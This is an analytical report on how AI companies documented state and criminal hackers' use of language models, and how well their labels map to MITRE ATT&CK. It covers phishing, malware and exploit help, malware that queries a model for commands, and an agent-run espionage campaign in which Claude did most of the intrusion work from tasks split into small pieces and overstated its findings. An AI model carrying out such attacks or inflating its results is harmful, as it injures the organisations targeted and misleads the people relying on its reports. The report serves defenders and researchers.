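# Mapping state hackers' use of large language models to ATT&CK techniques

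## The February 2024 report and the labels it proposed

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions, translate, and write prose or computer code. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Hacking groups that work for governments were trying out LLMs by 2023. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and its investor and partner Microsoft each published a post about five of these groups, from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, and said they had closed the groups' accounts. Satter's *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* quoted OpenAI's Bob Rotsted as saying this was one of the first times, "if not the first", that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers used its technology.

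Microsoft also labelled the different ways the groups had used LLMs, with terms such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". It said it was working with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, to add the labels to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two catalogues that MITRE maintains. Security teams use ATT&CK to describe intrusions in shared terms. With a good mapping, an analyst could compare an AI-assisted attack with an ordinary one and look for the steps where the model made a difference.

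### ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. MITRE began it in 2013 for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. It released the catalogue to the public in 2015 with 96 techniques. The part that covers company networks and cloud services now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

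A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls them the "why" and the "how". For example, if Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, wants a first foothold in a think tank's network, its tactic is Initial Access. It could send a deceptive email, which is the technique Phishing (T1566). Attaching a malicious file to the email is a narrower variant, the sub-technique Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001). A procedure is what a particular group actually did. MITRE's *Kimsuky* (2019) records emails carrying Word, Excel and HWP documents (HWP is a Korean word processor's format). Practitioners shorten tactics, techniques and procedures to TTPs.

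MITRE tries to describe behaviour without regard to the tool behind it. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) advise in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design paper, that a new behaviour probably belongs inside an existing technique unless attackers carry it out, or defenders counter it, differently. By that test, a phishing email drafted by a model still counts as phishing, since it reaches the same inbox and passes the same filters. Strom and colleagues also warn analysts against recording a technique that their source does not state, unless the incident could not have happened any other way. Microsoft's labels are hard to reconcile with either piece of advice.

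ATLAS is the companion catalogue to ATT&CK, for attacks on AI systems. Many headings have the same names in both, but the target differs. As MITRE defines it, Reconnaissance in ATLAS can include finding out what AI a victim runs and what AI research it does. *Obtain Capabilities* covers acquiring software and adapting it to target a particular AI-enabled system. Someone who studies a bank's fraud-detection model to get fraudulent payments past it is attacking an AI system. ATT&CK fits better when an attacker asks a chatbot to polish an email to the bank's staff, because the targets are people and AI is only the tool.

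All five of Microsoft's cases are of the chatbot-and-email kind. Microsoft mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that overrides its instructions, as a research subject, but none of the five profiles describes it. Microsoft still offered its labels for "ATT&CK or ATLAS" without saying which label belonged in which.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is what a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) set the baseline at what an attacker can already achieve with publicly available tools that use no AI.

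Uplift over that baseline can take three forms. The simplest is speed, such as when a competent programmer gets a working script in a minute instead of an hour. The second is skill that the attacker lacks, such as when a model helps someone with poor English write a convincing English email. Many other people could already write that email, so the model adds one more capable attacker but not a new kind of attack. The third is a new capability, something no attacker could do before, however skilled or well staffed. The distinction matters to defenders because speed leads to more of the same attacks and added skill leads to more attackers, while a new capability might defeat a defence that used to work.

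The distinction between speed and skill is less clear for state groups, which OpenAI pointed out may have a great deal of money and trained staff. An operator who can't translate a text may have a colleague who does so routinely, in which case the model gives the operator a new skill but saves the organisation only some time.

The word "enhanced" in the label "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques" implies an improvement, but Microsoft used the label for requests as ordinary as help with handling files.

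### How Microsoft and OpenAI found the accounts

Microsoft's threat intelligence unit follows more than 300 groups, 160 of them state actors, and studies the online identities and infrastructure they use. It collected the activity in the report from infrastructure it already associated with known groups, and shared its findings with OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its own platform. OpenAI terminated the accounts it identified. Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, told SC Media that the activity had appeared among the signals Microsoft normally uses to attribute attacks, and that the two companies had worked together to build confidence in the findings.

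The companies disclosed little more. OpenAI declined to give SC Media any information beyond its post. Neither Rotsted nor Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, would tell Reuters how many accounts the companies had suspended or how much activity they had seen.

This method finds groups Microsoft already knows when they connect from places it already watches. It could easily have missed a group with a fresh account and a clean connection, or one running a downloadable model on its own machines. The security company Genians says Kimsuky has since experimented with the latter. The count of five is therefore not an estimate of how many state groups were using LLMs in 2023. Microsoft called the profiles a sample, chosen to represent the behaviour that the industry would need to track.

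Another limit is that a chat log contains the attacker's request for a script but does not record whether the attacker ran it, or against whom. Chat logs are therefore good evidence of preparation but weak evidence of the later stages of an attack.

### Five groups and their labels

Microsoft names groups after weather, with blizzards for Russia, sleet for North Korea, sandstorms for Iran and typhoons for China. Other companies have their own names for roughly the same groups, and Microsoft describes these as "overlaps" rather than exact matches. The table omits prefixes such as "LLM-informed" and "LLM-enhanced".

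| Group | Country | Other names | Labels from Microsoft | One recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165) | APT28, Fancy Bear, STRONTIUM | Reconnaissance; scripting techniques | Research into satellite communication protocols and radar imaging |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima, THALLIUM | Vulnerability research; scripting techniques; social engineering; reconnaissance | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme |
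| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (linked to the Revolutionary Guard) | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc, CURIUM | Social engineering; scripting techniques; anomaly detection evasion | A phishing email in the name of an international development agency |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, BRONZE UNIVERSITY, CHROMIUM | Reconnaissance; scripting techniques; social engineering; operational command techniques | Translation, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them |
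| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda, SODIUM | Reconnaissance; scripting techniques; operational command techniques; technical translation and explanation | Translation of technical papers |

All five groups have the scripting label, and four have the reconnaissance label. "Reconnaissance" is a loose term for some of this activity. Microsoft suggested that Forest Blizzard's research on radar may have supported conventional military operations in Ukraine, which would be espionage or military research rather than scouting a network to break into. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions, on topics including intelligence agencies and notable individuals, to using a search engine.

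### Where the scheme comes apart

Microsoft assigned labels 17 times in the profiles, using seven different ones. The appendix at the end of the post, which Microsoft described as the full list, has nine. Only five labels appear in both: reconnaissance, scripting techniques, social engineering, vulnerability research and anomaly detection evasion.

Four labels in the appendix have no group attached to them: "LLM-aided development", "LLM-optimized payload crafting" (a payload is the code that carries out the attack once it reaches the target), "LLM-directed security feature bypass" and "LLM-advised resource development". Microsoft wrote that it had drawn the appendix partly from "other potential misuse of AI", so the list includes both uses that analysts saw and uses they expected to see.

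Strom and colleagues also allow ATT&CK to include techniques known only from published offensive research. But each technique's page has a separate place for examples of real use, so a reader can check whether anyone has recorded a case. Microsoft's appendix has no equivalent, and SC Media ran the list under a heading about nine new "threat tactics" that Microsoft had identified, although four of the nine had no published case behind them.

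The omissions from the appendix are harder to excuse. It leaves out "LLM-refined operational command techniques", which Microsoft gave to both Chinese groups, and "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation", which it gave to Salmon Typhoon. Microsoft had used the operational command label for Charcoal Typhoon's interest in advanced commands and deeper access to systems, behaviour typical of the post-compromise stages, after an intruder has entered a network. Microsoft offered the appendix as a common taxonomy for the whole industry, but a company that adopted it would have had no obvious category for this behaviour, one of the more worrying things in the report.

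The labels also overlap. Microsoft wrote that Charcoal Typhoon had used LLMs to support tool development and that Crimson Sandstorm had asked for help with .NET, the programming platform it uses to write its malware. Either use might have fit the label "LLM-aided development", but Microsoft gave both the scripting label instead.

The ambiguity is clearest for software flaws. Emerald Sleet used a model to understand publicly reported vulnerabilities, including Follina (CVE-2022-30190), a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. Microsoft labelled that "LLM-assisted vulnerability research". Charcoal Typhoon used models to understand "specific technologies, platforms, and vulnerabilities", which Microsoft labelled "LLM-informed reconnaissance". The definitions in the appendix do not separate the two labels, because reconnaissance includes gathering intelligence on potential vulnerabilities and vulnerability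 research includes understanding them.

The analysts may have distinguished between Emerald Sleet, which was reading up on a named flaw, and Charcoal Typhoon, which may have been surveying a field before choosing where to look. That would be a sensible rule, but Microsoft did not state it, and without the prompts nobody outside the two companies can test whether it fits. So someone counting the groups that used an LLM for vulnerability research could defend an answer of one or two.

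ATT&CK's distinction is clearer here because it sorts techniques by the attacker's goal. Information about a victim goes under Reconnaissance. Information about a flaw the attacker might exploit goes under Vulnerabilities (T1588.006), a sub-technique in Resource Development, the tactic for acquiring what an attack will need. Both groups' reading probably belongs under Vulnerabilities, unless Charcoal Typhoon was asking about a particular victim's systems.

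Microsoft wrote that it had mapped the behaviour to ATT&CK or ATLAS, but it printed no ATT&CK IDs. It also gave no counts, so readers cannot tell a group that asked one question from one that asked a thousand. MITRE's *Kimsuky (G0094)*, by contrast, lists the group's use of LLMs to learn about possible targets under T1591, Gather Victim Org Information, beside an older entry about collecting press releases and details of organisations' hierarchies. It treats the model as a detail of the procedure. But MITRE also created a sub-technique for attackers' use of AI tools, T1588.007, on 11 March 2024, according to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the entry.

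Counting the entries under T1591 in MITRE's version shows how common that kind of research is, but not how often attackers used a model for it. Microsoft's labels do show that AI was used, but they don't give the activity a fixed position in the attack, which an ID would have done with little extra effort.

### What the companies concluded about uplift

Both companies thought the LLMs had added little to the attackers' capabilities. Microsoft reported no significant attacks that used the LLMs it monitored closely, and no "particularly novel or unique" techniques resulting from attackers' use of AI. It said the groups treated AI as another productivity tool, and Burt told Reuters that the hackers were using the technology "like any other user". OpenAI wrote that the activity was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. In those tests, OpenAI and outside security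 experts had found that the model offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what was possible without AI.

The recorded uses support this, though the evidence is limited. Help with debugging, basic scripts and translation makes operators faster, and may give some skill to those who didn't know the language or how to program. Nothing in the profiles resembles a new capability. When Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that looked potentially malicious, the model refused.

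Still, neither post measures what the groups gained. Nobody compared phishing emails written with and without a model, or timed the scripting. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, wrote for the Associated Press that AI speeds up the production of such emails, which is very likely true, but Microsoft gave no figure. The judgement that uplift was limited rests on the GPT-4 tests and on how ordinary the requests looked. The finding of "no significant attacks" covers only the models that the companies monitored and the groups that they traced. It is decent evidence about what these five groups were doing with the models of 2023, but it should not be generalized to all state hackers or to later models.

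### Criticism

Some of the coverage overstated the findings. ITPro ran the headline *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI en masse to wage cyber attacks*, although Microsoft had reported no significant attacks and gave no figures for volume. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the attribution and told Reuters that it opposed "groundless smears and accusations against China". The companies had published little about their signals, so outsiders had little basis for judging that dispute.

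Security specialists who spoke to Bajak mostly accepted the facts and argued about responsibility. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, thought it obvious that bad actors would use LLMs once companies had released them. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". He had a point about the incentives, because Microsoft promoted its own Copilot for Security in the same post. That is a reason to read the post with care, but Microsoft played down the threat, whereas a company selling protection would be more likely to exaggerate it. Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer of AT&T, expected LLMs to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military, even if they posed no immediately obvious threat.

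The longest argument was about privacy. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that the companies could only have learned this by spying on chatbot sessions. Readers objected in the comments. One compared the practice to an email provider's spam filter, and another suggested that the companies might have detected the groups by other means and only then looked at their LLM use.

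Microsoft's account of its method supports that second reader, since the investigation began with infrastructure, but it does not settle Schneier's complaint. To report that a group had asked about Follina, or had wanted an email that would lure prominent feminists to a website, some person or program had to examine what the group typed, and OpenAI acknowledged using its own models to analyse how adversaries interact with its platform. Schneier returned to the subject in June 2024 in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, written with Barath Raghavan and published on Schneier on Security. Some people had responded that of course cloud companies monitor their users. Schneier and Raghavan argued that this reaction is itself the problem, because each generation takes the level of surveillance it grew up with as normal, much as fisheries scientists once took the depleted stocks of their early careers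 as the natural baseline.

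## What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft found at each stage of an attack

OpenAI became the main user of Microsoft's labels, sorting hackers' requests to ChatGPT under them in reports published from October 2024 to October 2025. Google, which makes the competing Gemini models, later organized its cases by attack stage instead. Both companies at first concluded that models made state hackers more productive without giving them new capabilities. Google's later reports describe attacks carried out largely by AI agents (programs that use a model to choose and carry out a series of steps), though the best-documented of these attacks involve criminals.

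### OpenAI's tables of requests

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) has tables that list a group's requests with a label for each. The label column is headed "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", although the scheme came from Microsoft, not MITRE. OpenAI kept the format in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), and an October 2025 update with the same title as the June report.

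Public reporting links CyberAv3ngers to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and to attacks on the small industrial computers that control pumps and machinery, including those of a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. A table in OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) lists 17 of the group's requests. OpenAI labels six as reconnaissance, four as post-compromise activity, three as vulnerability research, two as scripting and two as anomaly detection evasion. Five of the 17 appear below, each beside the nearest ATT&CK entry, which OpenAI did not supply.

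| Request | OpenAI's label | Nearest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of electricity companies and common industrial controllers in Jordan | Reconnaissance | Gather Victim Org Information (T1591) |
| Recently disclosed flaws in named products | Reconnaissance | Vulnerabilities (T1588.006) |
| Example code for process hollowing, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate program | Vulnerability research | Process Hollowing (T1055.012) |
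| Help with disguising code | Anomaly detection evasion | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) |
| How to copy the file where Windows keeps scrambled passwords | Post-compromise activity | Security Account Manager (T1003.002) |

The second row undermines the most charitable reading of Microsoft's scheme, which is that questions about a named flaw count as vulnerability research. OpenAI filed questions about flaws in named products under reconnaissance, and did the same in its *SweetSpecter* (2024), where a China-linked group asked about specific numbered flaws. Adding the two companies' counts together would mean adding different things. The third row is odd because process hollowing does not depend on a software flaw.

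OpenAI created the label in the last row, "LLM-assisted post-compromise activity", which appears in neither of Microsoft's two lists. It fills the gap Microsoft left when it dropped its operational command label from the appendix. OpenAI was less careful with other labels it added. In June 2025, it used "LLM guided infrastructure profiling" for extracting network addresses and host names from pasted text, which sounds like studying a target. In October, it gave the same label to an operator who was building command-and-control servers, which intruders use to direct malware. ATT&CK would put those two activities under different tactics.

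An ID in the table does not necessarily mean that the group used the technique. For example, T1003.002 is for attackers who have copied the password file, but OpenAI recorded only that someone asked how to copy it. ATT&CK's design paper rules out recording what a source does not state, so an analyst should leave that ID off the group's record until there is evidence from a victim.

### Google's stages

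Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers Iran, China, North Korea and Russia one at a time. Google's later reports also include diagrams that place a group's requests along the attack lifecycle, a rough sequence from reconnaissance to data theft.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini to study its targets and research phishing. The group then asked for help with lateral movement, command and control inside the victim's systems, and getting data out. Ordering the requests by attack stage shows that the group wanted help at five points in one campaign. OpenAI's labels don't show the stage, because a request under "scripting" might concern a scan before the break-in or a theft after it.

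However, these stages are broader than individual ATT&CK techniques. Lateral movement, for example, is a tactic that covers many techniques, so Google's account gives the group's goal but not its method.

### What a provider can see

An AI company sees what people type into its own service but rarely sees what happens next. OpenAI described attackers' use of its models as an intermediate phase, after they have acquired internet access and email accounts and before they release finished malware or messages. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it could not independently verify a malware developer's activity outside its platform. In June, it could not assess whether a fraudulent job-application scheme resembling North Korea's had succeeded.

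A company may see only fragments of an attacker's work, even on its own service. One Russian-speaking malware developer, whom OpenAI did not link to a state, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one improvement to the malware, then abandoned the account. OpenAI caught this developer, but someone who spread the work over several companies' models would be harder to track.

Models that attackers run themselves leave no record with any provider. In the June report, users of China-linked accounts asked ChatGPT for help installing models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. In the October report, Chinese-language operators looked into using DeepSeek to automate phishing, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead or which model they used. When OpenAI reports that a group gained no new capability, it therefore means only from OpenAI's own models, and the group may have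 gained more elsewhere.

Many of the cases also began with a tip. OpenAI found a set of accounts potentially linked to North Korea after an industry partner alerted it, and learned of SweetSpecter when a source saw the group sending malicious emails to OpenAI's staff. Like Microsoft's first five groups, the sample leans towards hackers someone was already watching.

Still, chat logs can contain information that nobody else has. While debugging code, the North Korea-linked users revealed web addresses that hosted malware unknown to security vendors. OpenAI shared the addresses, and several vendors' products now detect the malware. The Iranian group MuddyWater made a similar mistake when it gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

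Google has a further advantage because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported direct and indirect links between requests to Gemini and real attacks. A group called UNC6418, which Google has not attributed to any state, looked for particular email accounts and soon afterwards targeted all of them with phishing. This is strong evidence that the group used its research in the attack. The evidence is weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that researched individuals in Pakistan and later went after "similar targets" there.

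### Reconnaissance and social engineering

OpenAI and Google describe much the same behaviour at the reconnaissance stage, but Google puts more weight on speed. OpenAI thought that CyberAv3ngers could have found much of what it wanted with a search engine. It took a similar view of the accounts that shared infrastructure with the Chinese groups APT5 and APT15. Some of those accounts sought public information about US Special Operations Command and the locations of satellite ground terminals. Google reported that UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including technical job roles and salaries. Google argued that such help lets attackers move from research to targeting faster and on a broader scale. This is plausible, but Google published no timings.

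In social engineering, language models mostly help attackers with language. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply. The Chinese-language operators in OpenAI's October 2025 report, whose activity overlapped with a group known as UTA0388, used ChatGPT to draft polite emails from invented academics in Chinese, English and Japanese. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of the ChatGPT accounts, which ties this case to real attacks more firmly than most. OpenAI said the likely benefits were fewer language errors, better local phrasing and quicker fixes, though the operators still left implausible contact details in their signatures.

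Google warned that attackers can now largely remove the clumsy grammar that people have learned to look for in phishing emails. Technical filters don't rely on grammar, though. SweetSpecter asked ChatGPT for themes that would interest government employees and for variations on a recruitment message, but OpenAI's existing controls kept the group's malicious emails out of OpenAI staff's corporate inboxes.

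### Malware development and exploitation

State groups used models throughout the period to help write malware, which ATT&CK lists as sub-technique T1587.001. In August 2025 the Chinese group APT41 asked Gemini for help with code for several tools, including a command-and-control framework. MuddyWater, which had relied on publicly available tools, used Gemini as a research aid while building its own. Google called this an evolution in the group's capability, but did not show that MuddyWater would have failed without the model.

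Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports evidence of AI-written code in two malware programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked intruders used to target Ukrainian organisations. Both programs contain large amounts of harmless code as camouflage. Comments in CANFAIL describe blocks of code as unused, which suggests that a model wrote the filler on request. LONGSTREAM's filler includes 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving status. A programmer could write this kind of padding by hand, so the model probably did little more than save labour.

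The case for uplift is stronger in exploitation, the use of a software flaw to break into a system. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published demonstration exploits worked. Google judged that the resulting arsenal "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". Each check is ordinary work, but the group's staff may not have been able to do so many themselves. The uplift comes from speed, and a large enough gain could change which victims are worth attacking.

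In another case in the May report, a suspected Chinese group used two agent-based testing tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike could switch between scanning programs based on what it had found, while Strix looked for flaws and verified them. Google saw this as a move towards discovery with minimal human oversight. It did not report that the tools had got the group into either target.

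### Work inside the network

The reports describe many requests about the post-compromise stages but few confirmed results. In Google's November 2025 report, the suspected Chinese group that made five kinds of request had access tokens for Amazon's cloud service and asked Gemini how to use them. It also asked for help with Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Google said the group was unfamiliar with these systems and presumably wanted deeper access or data from a victim.

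Google classed this as productivity rather than a novel capability. The case seems to show added skill, which fits neither category. Many intruders already know how to work in cloud systems, so the technique isn't new. But a model could perhaps help a group carry on when it would otherwise have got stuck, and that may matter more to the victim than whether the technique is new.

### APT28, from chatbot to malware

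APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, offers the best comparison over time. In the February 2024 report, the group sought help with basic scripting tasks such as handling files. In June 2025, Google identified the group using new malware against Ukraine. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG.

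PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generation program. While the victim uses it, the malware sends prewritten prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The model returns Windows commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in live operations.

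APT28 has moved from using a model to prepare an attack to using one during the attack itself, which is a real change in how the group works. It is less clear how much the model adds to the group's abilities, since any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware in advance. Requesting the commands from a model keeps them out of the file, where a scanner might recognise them, and lets them vary from one run to the next. But the malware then needs a connection to Hugging Face, which a defender can block, and a working access token, probably a stolen one, which the platform can cancel.

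A mapping to ATT&CK would miss most of this. Collecting system details is System Information Discovery (T1082) and copying local documents is Data from Local System (T1005), whether a person or a model wrote the commands, so an ordinary data stealer would get the same two IDs.

The comparison is also flawed because the 2024 evidence came from accounts on OpenAI's service and the 2025 evidence came from malware. PROMPTSTEAL would not have appeared in OpenAI's logs, because it used another company's model on a third company's platform. APT28 has clearly tried something more ambitious, but the two reports don't measure how fast it progressed, and its operators may well still ask chatbots about file handling.

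### How Google's findings on uplift changed

Google's main finding in its January 2025 report on state-sponsored groups was that they used Gemini in every phase of an attack, for "productivity gains" rather than "novel capabilities" (SC Media, *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*). Google added in a later summary, *AI risk and resilience*, that the groups had largely failed to get past Gemini's safeguards.

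A November 2025 Google report described "a new operational phase of AI abuse". It listed five malware families with AI features. Google had seen three in real operations and considered the other two experimental. It tied only PROMPTSTEAL to a state. PROMPTFLUX, which was meant to rewrite its own code with Gemini's help, could not yet break into anything, and its file names suggested that criminals were behind it. Google concluded, as it had in January, that several of the state groups' requests to Gemini were aimed at productivity, so the report's summary makes a stronger claim than many of its cases support.

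Google's February 2026 report was less alarming. Google had not seen state groups achieve breakthrough capabilities, and although sellers were advertising autonomous agents, it had no evidence of their use in real attacks. These findings covered only what Google had seen. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which its Claude model carried out much of the intrusion.

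In May 2026 Google reported that several criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool if they already had a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model, though probably not Gemini, had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script's textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and invented severity score are good evidence that a model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google argued that a model had helped to find it because the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, which conventional scanners tend to miss and models are good at detecting. A human reviewer could also have found it. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

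The best-documented case in Google's September report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), was again probably criminal. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and handled troubleshooting and changes of network address without an operator. Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign, so the evidence covers what happened and not just what someone asked for. The case is also the clearest example of speed in the series, although nobody has said how long a human team would have needed.

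Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, reported that a range of state-linked as well as criminal groups had built AI into their attack frameworks in recent months. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported that criminal and state-sponsored attackers were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. This wide adoption is weaker evidence of uplift than the stolen credentials.

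At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agent-based testing frameworks. On 16 November, Google announced the attack that Otto (2026) covered in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The hackers used a system named exploit_agent. Their language doesn't show that they worked for the Russian state, so the case should not be classed as state activity without further evidence. Google also had a commercial interest, since its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promoted a Gemini-based defence product.

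Otto also reported Google's view that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave easily detected traces even when they succeed. That matters less to a thief who needs six hours in a network than to a spy who wants to stay for months, so state espionage groups may gain less from full automation than criminals do, at least until the tools become harder to detect.

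## Anthropic's count of techniques across 832 accounts

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has used ATT&CK more systematically than OpenAI or Google. It began with individual cases, and in June 2026 it published a count of the techniques found in 832 banned accounts.

### The cases before the count

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a Chinese actor who had used Claude for nine months against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The activity fell under 12 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. Claude helped with scanning tools, password cracking and plans for lateral movement (going from one machine or account to others inside a network). The actor appears to have compromised telecommunications companies and government databases. Because one request is enough to count a tactic, the total measures how widely the actor used Claude but not how much of the work Claude did.

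In mid-September, Anthropic detected a more automated campaign by an actor it named GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the actor as a Chinese state-sponsored group with roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

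The operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a framework they had built. The framework split each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Claude could also use common open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Using software around a model to let it carry out and link several stages of an attack is called orchestration.

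A person chose each target. In Anthropic's example, Claude then spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement and made the final decision about which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second.

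However, Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Objections to the GTG-1002 report

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to search for intruders. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners.

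The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that the report also lacked the ATT&CK mapping usual in such documents. Anthropic partly filled that gap in June 2026, when it gave the number of techniques and named a few. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Even if he was right about the motive, the intrusions could still have happened.

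Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done as well with ordinary tools. Klein came closest to answering this objection, the most important one for judging uplift, when he estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That would be a large gain in speed and staffing, but the estimate comes from the company that makes the model, and nobody has compared the campaign with one run by a human team.

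Klein also told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. The 80 to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it probably includes little or none of this preparation. A group without good programmers might not have been able to run the same campaign.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted publicity. This is possible, but state groups had been using ChatGPT and Gemini for years, and GTG-1002 may have thought Claude was the best tool. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on the choice of targets. The operators also worked office hours and took weekends off, which is weaker evidence.

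### How Anthropic made the count

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) started with accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The researchers kept the 832 accounts with enough detail, summarised each one's activity, and extracted the behaviours described in the summary. They then matched these behaviours to version 18 of ATT&CK. For instance, a summary about someone who wrote malware and disguised its code would yield Malware (T1587.001) and Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027). They also gave each account a risk score.

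The result was 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. About 1% of the observations came from ATT&CK's separate catalogue for mobile devices. Dividing the observations by the accounts gives an average of 16.7, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account. An "observation" therefore seems to be one technique in one account, however often the person asked about it. The dataset shows how many accounts used Claude for a technique, but not how heavily each account used Claude for it.

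| Behaviour | Level in ATT&CK | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | Tactic | 84.4% |
| Malware (T1587.001) | Sub-technique | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | Technique | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | Technique | 55.9% |
| Process Injection (T1055), running code inside a legitimate program | Technique | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement | Tactic | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

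Guru and colleagues concluded that most attackers used Claude to prepare attacks and that far fewer used it inside a victim's network. Lateral movement appeared in 6.5% of accounts but made up only 0.7% of observations, or about 97. The second share is much lower because a typical account contributed about 16 observations, and in accounts that involved lateral movement, only one or two observations concerned it.

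The figure for Data from Local System looks out of place. If more than half the accounts were collecting files from victims' computers, work after the break-in would be common. A likely explanation is that many people asked for a program to collect files, and the researchers recorded the program's purpose whether or not it was used. OpenAI's tables of requests have the same problem.

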